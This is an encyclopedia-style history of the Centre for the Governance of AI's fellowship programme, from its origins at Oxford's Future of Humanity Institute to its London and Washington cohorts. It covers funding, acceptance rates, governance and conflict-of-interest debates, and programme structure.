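# History of the GovAI fellowships, from the Future of Humanity Institute to an independent centre

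## Internships, visiting researchers and the first fellowship at Oxford, 2017 to 2020

The GovAI fellowships are research posts, usually three months long, for people who want to enter AI governance, which is the study and practice of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which runs them, began as a small group at Yale University, spent its early years inside an Oxford research institute, and relaunched as an independent nonprofit in October 2021. The fellowship began in 2019. Before that, people came to the group through an internship or an affiliation, or by contacting it directly.

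Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the group, defined AI governance on a slide for a machine learning workshop in December 2017. *Governing the AI Revolution* describes it as the problem of finding "global norms, policies, and institutions" under which people would build and use advanced AI to good effect. The word "advanced" narrows the subject, since the group cared mainly about systems that nobody had yet built. GovAI's *About us* statement compares the long-term effects of such systems to those of the industrial revolution. The field was otherwise very broad. In *Fireside Chat*, a discussion between two of the group's staff, Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, Anderljung described it as everything needed to make AI go well apart from technical AI safety, the engineering side of the problem. That includes law, economics and international relations, among other subjects,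 and no degree covered it. Garfinkel, by then a research fellow, said his highest credential in the area was still an undergraduate degree in an unrelated subject.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from its foundation in 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI studied the long-run prospects of humanity. Its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) divides the research into four areas: big-picture questions, which FHI called macrostrategy; AI safety; biological risk; and "AI strategy", meaning the effect of geopolitics and governance structures on the development of advanced AI. The last area became AI governance. FHI was small and expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017.

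GovAI dates its founding to 2016 at Yale, with Dafoe as founding director. Open Philanthropy, an American funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, supported the move towards Oxford by recommending two gifts to Yale, totalling $299,320, for research Dafoe would lead on the global politics of AI. The money covered two full-time research assistants and Dafoe's salary and relocation costs. He was to do part of the work at FHI over the following year.

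FHI launched the Governance of AI Program in the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018). By the end of 2018 the Program had five full-time researchers and a new name, the Center for the Governance of AI. GovAI (2018) described the change as a way of signalling past and planned growth. The Center remained part of FHI and drew on its operations staff and its funding, to which Open Philanthropy had just added £13.3 million.

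### Ways in before the fellowship

Early hiring was informal. Garfinkel recalled that around 2016 almost nobody was working on the long-term governance of AI. He described Dafoe's search for research assistants as "fairly non-competitive", since so few people were interested. Garfinkel worked for Dafoe as a research assistant for about a year while holding a second job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

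FHI also took interns, though mostly for technical work. In the second quarter of 2017, some months before the Governance of AI Program existed, Clare Lyle joined as a research intern and worked with the researcher Miles Brundage on AI strategy, including a workshop report on AI and security. Three other interns who joined that quarter, Girish Sastry, William Saunders and Neal Jean, helped Owain Evans research how to prevent catastrophes while an AI system learns by trial and error. When FHI invited more applications that summer, it asked for people with a machine learning background to work on AI safety.

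By the turn of 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a separate internship in governance. Its New Year update listed two internships still open to applicants, an AI Policy and Governance Internship and an AI Safety and Reinforcement Learning Internship. The update gave only the title of the governance internship, without its length, stipend, number of places or entry requirements. In an advertisement for interns in technical AI safety, FHI offered work on a specific project and asked for a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field. Those requirements are unlikely to have applied to policy work, so the advertisement is a poor guide to the terms of the governance internship.

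Research affiliates had looser ties to GovAI. GovAI reported that in 2018 they were "often in residence" and came from institutions such as ETH Zurich and Yale. Affiliates and collaborators soon outnumbered core researchers, by 16 to seven in the 2019 annual report (GovAI, 2019) and by 21 to nine in the next (GovAI, 2020). Only some of them were newcomers, and affiliation was at least as much a way of keeping people as of bringing them in. Brundage was an affiliate while working at OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who had helped to manage the Center, is listed as one in the report for 2020, the year she left.

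Visits by senior academics were also meant to draw established scholars towards questions about AI. In 2019 the Center hosted the economist Anton Korinek and the political scientists Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and Sarah Kreps, along with the team of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Barnhart and Trager came back in 2020 as Visiting Senior Research Fellows, and Eoghan Stafford joined as a Visiting Researcher. Established scholars also brought their own research agendas, which did not always involve AI. In 2020 Barnhart and Trager published an article with Dafoe and Elizabeth Saunders of Georgetown University, arguing that women's suffrage helps to explain why democracies rarely fight one another.

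Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $450,000 to GovAI, which intended to use the money for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The foundation Good Ventures gives the same amount and purpose in its own record of the grant. The funder did not name the visitors, but they were probably Barnhart, Trager and Stafford, since the numbers closely match the three arrivals of 2020. The grant was formally for general support, so GovAI was not required to spend it on the visits. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists university research groups, passed the funds on. If the three visits cost the same, each came to $150,000, probably far more than a three-month stay for a beginner.

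### The launch of 2019

These routes were of little use to capable people whom GovAI did not already know. At the end of 2018, GovAI reported a steady flow of applications and expressions of interest from around the world, and said it was working with FHI's operations team to expand its hiring capacity. The Governance of AI Fellowship, also called the GovAI Fellowship, followed in 2019. Over 250 people applied, and five fellows came that summer.

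Five places for more than 250 applications meant an acceptance rate of a little under 2 per cent. This shows that interest had changed completely in three years. Dafoe had once had trouble finding anyone, and now the group was turning away about 49 in every 50 applicants. The rate is much weaker evidence of how good a candidate had to be, because acceptance rates also depend on how widely an organisation advertises and how much work its application form demands. GovAI published no breakdown of the applicants by experience or by the stage at which they dropped out. The rate also reflects how few people a small group could look after, since five fellows were already a heavy load for a core team of seven.

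The acceptance rate is an unsteady measure. In 2020 GovAI welcomed seven fellows and put the rate at around 5 per cent, up from under 2 per cent the year before. If the rate counts the fellows who came, GovAI received roughly 140 applications, a fall of more than two-fifths, while the number of places rose by two. If it counts offers, and some people declined, there were more applications than that. Either way, the higher rate is no evidence that the standard fell.

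GovAI reported how many fellows it had in these two years but not who they were or what they worked on. Its 2019 report names the year's other arrivals, including researchers, doctoral students and policy affiliates, but not the five fellows. Several papers from the period have junior co-authors who might have been fellows, but identifying them as fellows without a source would be guesswork.

### Three months to find out

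Anderljung gave the fullest early account of the fellowship's purpose in September 2020, when he invited questions on an online forum popular with effective altruists. *AMA* (Anderljung, 2020) describes the fellowship as a three-month stint of research that would help people get up to speed with AI governance and test their fit for it. The second aim explains the length. Anderljung argued in the same thread that most of a person's impact in a role comes after the first year. By that standard, nobody should expect a fellow to achieve much in three months, but both the fellow and GovAI could learn whether the work suited the fellow without a long commitment.

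Anderljung had said in the conversation with Garfinkel that since 2016 the field had failed to build institutions that gave people clear pathways in, and that the fellowship was one attempt to provide one. He could name few others: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and junior roles at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. He guessed that there were fewer than a dozen such openings a year. Five or seven fellowships were therefore a sizeable share of the field's entry-level places, which helps explain why so many people applied.

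The thread says little about selection. One reader had drafted a research proposal on the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt European Union rules, but had missed the deadline for another FHI scheme. Anderljung suggested the fellowship, warned that GovAI received many more good applications than it could accept, and offered to look at the reader's work in any case. His warning is better evidence of a shortage of places than either acceptance rate, because it concerns only good applications. He gave no selection criteria. He listed expertise he wanted more of at GovAI, including institutional design, AI forecasting, history, economics and the ability to turn research into policy proposals, but he was referring to the organisation as a whole.

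He was more forthcoming about supervision. New fellows often began by writing down at least five research ideas and scoring each for fit, importance, excitement and tractability (how likely the work is to get anywhere). The exercise was meant to stop people from settling on the first idea that came to hand. It also suggests that fellows did much of the choosing after they arrived. From then on his advice was practical:

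- Decide early what kind of output to aim for, because reworking a piece from one style into another can take up to 20 hours.
- Write outlines often, and start writing sooner than feels comfortable.
- Talk the ideas through with other people, and tell them exactly what feedback would help.

He also urged beginners to support a senior researcher's existing agenda rather than persuade that researcher to help with their own. This advice is slightly at odds with the list of five ideas, and he did not explain how fellows should balance the two.

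Anderljung supervised several fellows himself. He thought a supervisor needed, above all, to understand the research well enough to contribute to it, and then to have common sense, skill with people and a willingness to stay in the background. In 2020, supervising fellows was one duty of a project manager who also handled budgets, visas, recruitment, events and the website. GovAI later made it a separate job, called Research Manager.

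### The neighbouring schemes at FHI

Other programmes in the same building had confusingly similar names. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI* page lists them together, and the table shows the main differences.

| Scheme | Length | Intended for | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of AI Fellowship | Three months | Individual visitors | Governance of advanced AI |
| AI Alignment Fellowship | Three months or more | Individual visitors | Theory or design of AI that acts in line with human aims |
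| Summer Research Fellowship | Six to eight weeks | A summer cohort | Anything within FHI's interests |
| Research Scholars Programme | Two years | Researchers without a doctorate, or postdocs changing field | Open, with time to explore new areas |
| Academic visitor | A few days to a year | Researchers with a host at FHI | A project of core relevance to FHI |

Of FHI's schemes, the Summer Research Fellowship is the easiest to mistake for GovAI's fellowship. For 2020, FHI offered six to twelve places in Oxford from 13 July to 21 August, with a stipend, according to Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020). Applicants had to send a research proposal of 300 to 500 words, and FHI expected a research article or something similar at the end. Fellows could spend the six weeks on biological risk or moral philosophy without working on AI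 at all, though Anderljung supervised people on both schemes.

FHI announced the Research Scholars Programme in June 2018, before the Governance of AI Fellowship existed. It gave people two years to become familiar with a new area, and is unrelated to the one-year Research Scholar post that GovAI created later. Doctoral students could also join. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight full scholarships for students starting in 2019–20, with office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme. GovAI hoped both schemes would bring in new researchers, and in 2019 it welcomed Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot as doctoral scholars.

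### Plans and cohorts, 2020 and 2021

At the end of 2019, GovAI planned to run the fellowship twice in 2020, with spring and summer cohorts. In a conversation with Garfinkel, Anderljung mentioned ten fellowships a year, which would fit two cohorts about the size of the first. He added that it was still unclear whether GovAI could bring people on-site "this summer". The conversation is undated, but that doubt and his parting wish that listeners "stay safe" place it in the first months of the pandemic.

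Seven fellows joined in 2020, in what GovAI called "another round". This suggests a single cohort, though the phrase could also describe two small groups chosen from one set of applications. GovAI did not record which season they started in, or whether they worked in Oxford or from home.

The next round was delayed. In September 2020 Anderljung expected to open applications within about a month, for a start in January or July 2021. By the end of December GovAI expected to open them in spring 2021, too late for a January start.

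The pandemic is the obvious explanation, and Anderljung's remark lends it some support for the summer of 2020. There is no similar remark about the later delay, and GovAI gave no reason for it in its annual report. Staffing may have mattered as much. Leung left during 2020, Alexis Carlier arrived as a project manager, and in September Anderljung was still recruiting a colleague to share a workload that included the fellowship. Anyone applying in spring 2021 would also have applied to a group in its last months at Oxford.

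## Leaving the university and running two cohorts a year, 2021 to 2024

Allan Dafoe's next job led GovAI to leave Oxford. In 2021 he had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The university told GovAI that he could not hold appointments at both places, and that the group could remain an Oxford research centre only if he did. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's notice to the effective altruism community, describes independence as the group's response to these constraints.

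The staff had already thought about setting up a nonprofit. They expected much less administration outside the university and more room to try new activities, and most of the group's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway. GovAI did not explain why the centre could not have stayed at Oxford under another director. Garfinkel, who took over that year, was a research fellow at FHI and kept that post. The advantages of leaving may well have mattered as much as the rule about appointments. GovAI now says only that it left the university to become an independent nonprofit, which makes the move sound planned rather than a response to a staffing problem.

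The separation took several months. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates independence to June 2021, but GovAI probably only announced the change then, since its notice describes a group still forming a board and raising money. GovAI announced its relaunch on 29 October 2021. It broke with Oxford in 2021 and stopped depending on a sponsoring charity in 2024, so the 2023 independence date in some online summaries matches neither event.

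### What independence changed

At first, little changed for fellows. GovAI stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI, and said its core research would stay largely the same. It promised to keep running the fellowship and to expand its training and other support for the field, with an annual conference, prizes for student research and perhaps scholarships. Garfinkel became Acting Director while also leading FHI's own AI governance team. Dafoe became President, an advisory role, and ran a team on long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind.

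For its first three years outside Oxford, GovAI was not legally independent. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave it temporary fiscal sponsorship, which means that an existing charity receives and administers money for a new organisation. GovAI later named the sponsor as Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects of this kind. GovAI ran its own affairs day to day, but the sponsor's trustees had authority over it, and its own advisory board could only make recommendations. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the sponsorship ended in 2024 and GovAI created two legal entities, an American charity and a British subsidiary.

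Garfinkel reported at the start of 2022 that GovAI had raised $3.8 million for the coming years from donors including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He did not say how much would go to fellows. Leaving Oxford changed who administered GovAI's money but had much less effect on who gave it. Open Philanthropy had supported the group since its Yale days and remained by far the largest source. According to EA Forum, it had given nearly $3 million by July 2022, compared with a little over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) records another $3 million, recommended by Open Philanthropy in May 2023.

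Garfinkel thought the main gain from leaving the university was flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design. The fellowship grew quickly afterwards, from seven fellows in 2020 to 36 in 2024, but funding and public interest in AI also grew over those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from leaving. The clearest administrative gain was that GovAI could create posts dedicated to the fellowship, including a Research Manager to run it.

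### The objection about DeepMind

Under the first version of the plan, Dafoe would have co-led GovAI while working for DeepMind. A forum reader called ofer objected almost at once. GovAI's research agenda included questions about when governments should take control of AI companies and what legal tools they could use. Such regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, so an Alphabet employee at the head of GovAI would have a conflict of interest over what the group published on the subject and what it chose not to study. The reader first claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price, then withdrew the claim in January 2022, describing it as somewhere between inaccurate and wrong. The objection does not depend on that claim, because an employee can have reasons to avoid harming an employer without any such duty.

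GovAI replied that research on regulation would continue. Most of its earlier policy work, it said, had been cautious and had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet settled its rules, but expected three safeguards:

- People with a clear conflict over a candidate or a piece of research would withdraw from the decision. GovAI's example was a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behaved.
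- No single group out of industry, policy and academia would hold a majority on the board.
- Dafoe would share the leadership with others.

GovAI also expected that most of its collaborators would have other employers and would not work under its close direction.

By the relaunch, GovAI had gone further than it had in its reply. Garfinkel led the organisation and had the final say on most decisions, while Dafoe advised. The new policy said that GovAI did not currently accept funding from private companies and would refuse any donation that might compromise its independence. The reader welcomed this but also wanted a rule for the future, because the hope of company money could itself influence research. The reader also asked whether "private" covered companies listed on a stock exchange. The later wording rules out donations from "for-profit organisations", which includes listed companies.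 The same reader noticed that the 2021 annual report included a donor the policy did not list. GovAI explained that the donor wished to remain anonymous, and confirmed that it was a non-profit organisation with money from outside the AI industry.

Recusal works well for specific decisions, such as hiring a candidate or publishing a ranking. It is much weaker against the second half of the objection, because board members can't withdraw from a decision about a project that was never proposed. It also doesn't address conflicts of interest that fellows themselves may have. Some former fellows have gone to DeepMind and OpenAI, and a fellow who may later want a job at an AI company can have a reason to go easy on it, whoever sits on the board.

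GovAI later published work in favour of regulation. In 2023 several of its researchers contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argued that self-regulation by AI companies would not be enough and considered giving governments the power to license the most advanced systems. This counts against the worry that GovAI would avoid the topic. It is weaker evidence against subtler bias, since licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors.

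Dafoe's part in the conflict of interest ended in 2024, when the advisory board he chaired became a formal board of directors and he left. In April 2026, GovAI listed Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner as its directors. The conflict-of-interest policy, with its rules on recusal and its bar on company donations, was still online in May 2026. But it named Dafoe as chair and Effective Ventures as sponsor, both two years out of date, so it may not reflect current practice. The donors GovAI named for 2024 were all foundations or individuals, though several others were anonymous.

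### When the winter cohorts began

In its relaunch announcement of October 2021, GovAI called the fellowship "twice-annual" and listed it among the activities it would maintain. Two cohorts a year may already have been normal, or GovAI may have been describing a plan. It had also planned two cohorts for 2020, but there is no firm evidence that it held them. At the relaunch, it was accepting applications only for the summer, though its opportunities page offered "Summer and Winter Fellowships" at about the same time, when its student prizes were due to open in summer 2022.

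The earliest winter cohort with a definite date is the 2023 one, which GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* describes. There was probably also a winter cohort in early 2022. Lennart Heim, who became well known for his work on governing AI through computing hardware, began at GovAI as a Winter Fellow. He then became a Research Scholar, a one-year post, and after that a staff researcher, and he had left by May 2024. If he had started in early 2023, he would barely have had time for all three roles. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* also says that he became a leading figure in the field within two years, which points to 2022.

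The same report credits Emma Bluemke, who managed the fellowship for about two years until early 2024, with building it up from a loosely organised cohort of four. She must have started around the beginning of 2022, and GovAI had 12 fellows that year. If the four were the first winter cohort, the summer cohort had eight, but GovAI did not publish the split, and the four could have been an earlier cohort.

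| Year | Cohorts GovAI reported on, with date of report | Fellows | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Summer (23 November 2022) | 12, probably including a winter cohort | No figure |
| 2023 | Winter (17 May 2023), summer (13 December 2023) | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | Winter (15 May 2024), summer (13 November 2024) | 36 | 9,700 |

The number of applicants rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024, while the number of fellows rose by half. Dividing each year's fellows by its applicants gives an acceptance rate of about 3.6 per cent in 2023 and below 0.4 per cent in 2024. But GovAI planned to send out work tests for the summer of 2024 in January, so many of that summer's fellows had probably applied in 2023, and some of the 9,700 people who applied in 2024 must have wanted places in 2025. If all 9,700 had been competing for the more than 60 places GovAI planned for 2025, the rate would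 have been about 0.6 per cent, still far lower than in 2023.

Garfinkel wrote in the 2024 report that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years. Unless he rounded up a lot, GovAI had fewer than a hundred applicants in about 2021. It had received over 250 in 2019 and perhaps 140 in 2020, so interest seems to have fallen for two years before it rose. The late and uncertain timetable of 2020 and 2021 may have discouraged people, or GovAI may simply have advertised less. The later surge is easier to explain, because governments and the public began to take advanced AI seriously during 2023. GovAI also noticed more mid- and late-career applicants who wanted to move into the field. By November 2024 it described the fellowship as open to "established professionals" as well as people early in their careers.

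### Three months in Oxford

Applicants for 2023 knew much more about how GovAI would judge them than applicants in 2020 had. Written submissions were due by 15 January, followed by a paid work test in February, an interview in March and decisions in April. GovAI looked for clear, insightful and even-handed research and for relevant expertise, which could take many forms. It also wanted judgement about which research directions were feasible and worth pursuing, and what it called team fit, meaning openness to criticism, honesty about uncertainty and a serious interest in an AI governance career. It required no degree, but expected the strongest candidates to have done relevant graduate study or research.

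Successful applicants moved to Oxford, where they had a desk in the office, lunch on weekdays and a stipend. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* describes what they could expect between June and August. Fellows spent the first week or two exploring topics, then settled on a proposal with advice from mentors and from Garfinkel, GovAI's director. They chose their own topics, as fellows seem to have done in 2020, but GovAI now limited the time for choosing and involved its director in the decision. The fellowship lasted only about twelve weeks, so a fellow who was still undecided after a month would have had little time left to write.

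Each fellow had a main mentor from the GovAI team and introductions to people with similar interests, often affiliates or former fellows. The Research Manager helped them work out what kind of output would be most useful, such as a report, a journal article or a blog post. In the weeks that followed, fellows attended seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts, and joined meetings where GovAI's researchers discussed unfinished work. They also set aside time to talk to staff about what to do next.

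By GovAI's account, Bluemke added much of this structure, including the regular expert sessions, career advice and chances to do practical policy work, so that fellows no longer depended entirely on one supervisor. This mattered more as the cohorts grew. GovAI's own researchers could not easily supervise thirty-six fellows in a year, and in 2024 the organisation relied increasingly on outside supervisors. Valerie Belu took over the fellowship from Bluemke early that year.

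### What the fellows worked on

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* says that some fellows entered entirely new intellectual territory and others extended earlier work, and GovAI used almost the same words about every cohort up to summer 2024. GovAI's researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 pieces of work between January 2023 and March 2024. Individual papers are hard to connect to fellows because the annual report lists this work by author without marking which pieces began in a fellowship.

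During the 2024 Winter Fellowship, for example, Jamie Bernardi co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* with Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves, Heim and Anderljung. According to the paper, most plans for managing AI risks try to control which systems companies build and how those systems spread. This becomes harder as more developers learn to build them, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper therefore proposes that society prepare for the systems it cannot keep out of circulation.

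Their framework sorts the possible measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. They worked through examples from election interference, cyberterrorism and failures to control an AI system, and described a three-step cycle for adapting, with recommendations for governments, companies and others. The argument limits the case for regulation that GovAI's researchers were making elsewhere, because rules for a handful of leading developers achieve less once many others can do what those developers do.

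GovAI chose the paper as one of its highlights of 2024 and cited it in its account of the limits of regulation. Bernardi kept working on the subject. According to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*, he joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, as a fellow in 2024 to look for practical steps that governments could take to help society adapt. Before coming to GovAI, he had co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and run its course on AI safety. The three months at GovAI gave him a chance to move from teaching the field to writing about it. The paper also shows how former fellows could contribute to later fellows' work, since Heim had been a Winter Fellow only about two years earlier.

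### A part-time course for policy people

Three months of full-time research in Oxford suited few people who already worked in government, or who wanted to but had no interest in writing papers. In April 2023 GovAI announced the GovAI Policy Program, an eight-week, part-time course of guided reading, workshops and seminars. It covered AI standards and regulation, AI hardware governance, and international cooperation, and included exercises on policy questions and discussions with experts. Participants did not have to produce research, and GovAI designed the material to fit around a job or a degree.

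The first round was a pilot, open by invitation to people recommended by GovAI's partners. Most had to have a graduate degree, be studying for one or have at least two years of relevant professional experience. According to the 2023 annual report, the course was for current and future policy practitioners in the United States, and many participants found the materials and exercises valuable. GovAI did not report how many people took part or what they did afterwards.

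GovAI expected to repeat the course in April or May 2024, but probably did not. Its plans for 2025 included an improved version of the course "first trialed in 2023", and it mentioned no round in between. The staff had plenty of other work in 2024, because the fellowship was expanding by half, Bluemke was leaving and GovAI was preparing to separate from its sponsor.

### The end of FHI

The university closed FHI in April 2024, between GovAI's winter and summer cohorts. The fellowship did not need a new home because it no longer belonged to the institute. GovAI had its own funding and staff, and its sponsor was a separate charity. It published its report on the winter fellows in May and received the summer cohort in Oxford as planned.

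## The move to London and the new programmes of 2025 and 2026

GovAI stayed in Oxford for some time after the university closed FHI. In July 2024 GovAI invited applications for the 2025 Winter Fellowship, with a deadline of 11 August. Ogar (2024) reproduced the terms in *Center for the Governance of AI Winter Fellowship 2025 (£9,000 stipend)* on Opportunity Desk, a scholarships and jobs website. Fellows would spend three months in Oxford for £9,000, the same place and pay as the summer before. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025*, the call for the next round, offers £11,000 and a desk in "our new London office". GovAI planned to contact applicants about work tests in January 2025, so it had probably settled on London by the end of 2024.

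GovAI announced the launch of its London office on 6 June 2025, three days before the summer fellows were due to start. The 2025 winter fellows had finished by then. GovAI had recruited them to work in Oxford, and they probably did, but its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* names no city, and some of them may have spent time in London if the office was in use before its launch.

GovAI said little about why it moved. In its announcement, it mentioned new possibilities for collaboration in the UK, and guests from academia, industry, government and civil society. This describes an advantage of London more than it explains the decision. The advantage is real, since government departments, DeepMind and the AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced AI systems) are all in London. FHI's closure had also removed one reason to stay in Oxford, though GovAI did not make that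 connection. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the year an important step forward for its talent programmes. GovAI used the new office to experiment with co-working space and networking events, which fits its stated hope of more collaboration.

### Dates, pay and who could apply

| Cohort | Dates | Place | Pay | Whom GovAI invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | June to August 2024 | Oxford | £9,000 | Early-career people, or anyone new to the field |
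| Winter 2025 | Early 2025 | Oxford, as advertised | £9,000 | Early-career people, or established professionals new to the field |
| Summer 2025 | 9 June to 31 August 2025 | London | £11,000 | As for Winter 2025 |
| Fall 2025 | 15 September to 5 December 2025, as planned | Washington | $18,000 | Early- and mid-career professionals with the right to work in the US |
| Winter 2026 | 19 January to 10 April 2026 | London | £11,000 | As for Winter 2025 |
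| Summer 2026 | 8 June to 28 August 2026 | London | £12,000 | Early-career people to experienced professionals, on two tracks |
| Summer 2026 | 8 June to 28 August 2026 | Washington | $21,000 | Early-career people to experienced professionals with the right to work in the US |
| Winter 2027 | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | London | £12,000 | As for Summer 2026 in London |
| Winter 2027 | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | Washington | $21,000 | As for Summer 2026 in Washington |
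| Summer 2027 | 7 June to 27 August 2027 | London and Washington | No figure | As for Summer 2026 in each city |

Advertised pay in the UK rose by £2,000 with the move and by another £1,000 a year later, so a fellow in summer 2026 received a third more than a fellow in summer 2024. Later fellows were not necessarily a third better off, because these figures do not account for inflation or the difference between Oxford and London rents. GovAI also contributed to travel in both cities. Its UK calls for winter 2027 use "salary" instead of "stipend". This may be only a change of wording, since the amount stayed at £12,000 and pay had always been listed under a heading that began with "Salary".

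GovAI widened its description of the people it wanted in two steps. In its call for summer 2024, it invited "early-career individuals or individuals new to the field". An experienced civil servant who had never worked on AI could already apply, but might not have felt invited. By August 2024, GovAI had changed the second group to "established professionals new to the field", which made the invitation explicit without changing who could apply. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* widened the description again, to a range from early-career people to experienced researchers or policy professionals "with established track records in adjacent fields".

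GovAI also changed its terms for senior people. In 2024 the only flexibility it offered was to let fellows come outside the usual season in exceptional cases. From the summer 2025 round it was sometimes willing to adjust the pay, place or hours for candidates with exceptional profiles, and by summer 2026 the call had a separate heading and email subject line for them. These changes were practical, because a three-month, full-time post in another city is much harder to accept for someone with a permanent job than for a recent graduate.

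GovAI's examples of useful expertise moved towards policy and security at about the same time. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* still listed history, sociology, philosophy and law. Half a year later, GovAI left out those four and named biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management. It added that relevant expertise was by no means limited to these examples, and it still required no degree.

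### Washington

GovAI opened its Washington fellowship in a hurry. *Centre for the Governance of AI DC Fellowship 2025/2026 ($18,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2025) listed it on 14 May 2025 with a deadline of 25 May. GovAI had not yet decided whether to start in September or the following January, and it asked applicants which they preferred (GovAI, *DC Fellowship 2025/26*). It chose September (GovAI, *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, 2026). The second Washington cohort seems to have been in summer 2026, so there was probably no winter cohort.

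The three months follow the same pattern as in London, but the Washington programme concentrates on how the American political system shapes AI policy, while London fellows can study how AI is governed anywhere in the world. At the launch, GovAI asked for candidates from "a broad set of political perspectives". GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes the programme as bipartisan and commits to good-faith engagement across political lines. GovAI's UK calls for applications contain nothing similar.

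Small changes in how GovAI introduced itself to American applicants also suggest an interest in bipartisanship. In 2025 it listed four think tanks where its staff, affiliates and former fellows had experience. For summer 2026 it added the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, both on the American right. It also dropped AI regulation from its list of areas of expertise but kept "barriers to innovation". GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists regulation again and omits barriers to innovation. These lists are weak evidence of what fellows study, and the reversal suggests that GovAI was adjusting its presentation more than its research. Bipartisanship makes sense in any case, because people who want to work on policy in Washington need to be useful whichever party is in power.

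The eligibility rules for Washington are stricter than those for London in one respect and looser in others. GovAI accepts only candidates who already have the right to work in the United States, whereas it can sponsor three-month work visas for London. The statement on its opportunities page that it takes applications "from anywhere in the world" is therefore true of only some of its programmes. For Washington, it explicitly welcomes promising undergraduates, and it may also arrange a part-time fellowship, with pay in proportion, for think-tank researchers, government staffers and other professionals who already work in the city. Washington fellows receive $21,000 for winter 2027, which is worth more than the £12,000 paid in London at any recent exchange rate, though living costs differ too.

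GovAI planned to expand the Washington programme, and listed a larger presence in the city among its main plans for 2026. By that autumn, it had advertised for a Washington chief of staff and for a research manager to look after about ten fellows in each cohort of roughly 20. The posts suggest that Washington was becoming a second base for GovAI as well as a second site for the fellowship.

In 2025, GovAI also relaunched the part-time policy course it had piloted in 2023. The 2026 course, called the GovAI U.S. AI Policy Program, ran for 12 weeks from early September to early December, four weeks longer than the invitation-only pilot. It was free and open to policy professionals in American government and think tanks. Participants were asked for five hours a week, three for reading and two for live sessions after working hours. A congressional staffer could take the course without leaving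 their job, which is difficult with the fellowship, even in its part-time version.

### Research and Applied Tracks

Until 2026, every call for the UK fellowship was for people to do research. For summer 2026, GovAI split the fellowship into a Research Track, which continued the old fellowship, and an Applied Track for other kinds of work. Opportunity Desk (2026) was advertising the first applied places, with the same £12,000 stipend, on 1 January.

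GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* gives examples of "past" applied projects, including organising an event, managing a project on policy engagement, drawing up a communications strategy for a new AI safety organisation, and writing policy memos for decisions that were under way. The track was new, so some people had evidently done such work at GovAI before the fellowship was split. The split gave them a formal place and, probably more important, made it clear to people without research ambitions that they could apply.

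GovAI's reason was a shortage of staff in the field. It said that the roles most in demand included operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who work directly with policymakers, but it gave no vacancy figures. Its own recruitment offers some support. In November 2026 it had a vacancy for a head of hiring, and it had recently closed applications for two research managers, a talent programme manager and the Washington chief of staff. This is stronger evidence of one growing organisation's needs than of the whole field's, but GovAI hears from many of the other employers. If those employers mostly lacked managers, training people only for research would make little sense.

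At first, applied fellows were to choose their own projects, spending two weeks exploring options with a mentor and ten weeks doing the work. GovAI would consider almost anything that prepared them for a useful career outside research. That plan changed before or soon after the first fellows arrived. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI or its partner organisations pitch the projects, and partners had already submitted some for summer 2026. These partners included the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), the safety research organisation Far.AI and the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative.

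A fellow with a clear idea loses some freedom when others set the task. But operations and communications work serves other people, and a beginner who invents a project alone may produce a strategy that nobody uses. A partner provides a real user and perhaps a future employer. GovAI did not explain the change, but these benefits seem the most likely reason for it.

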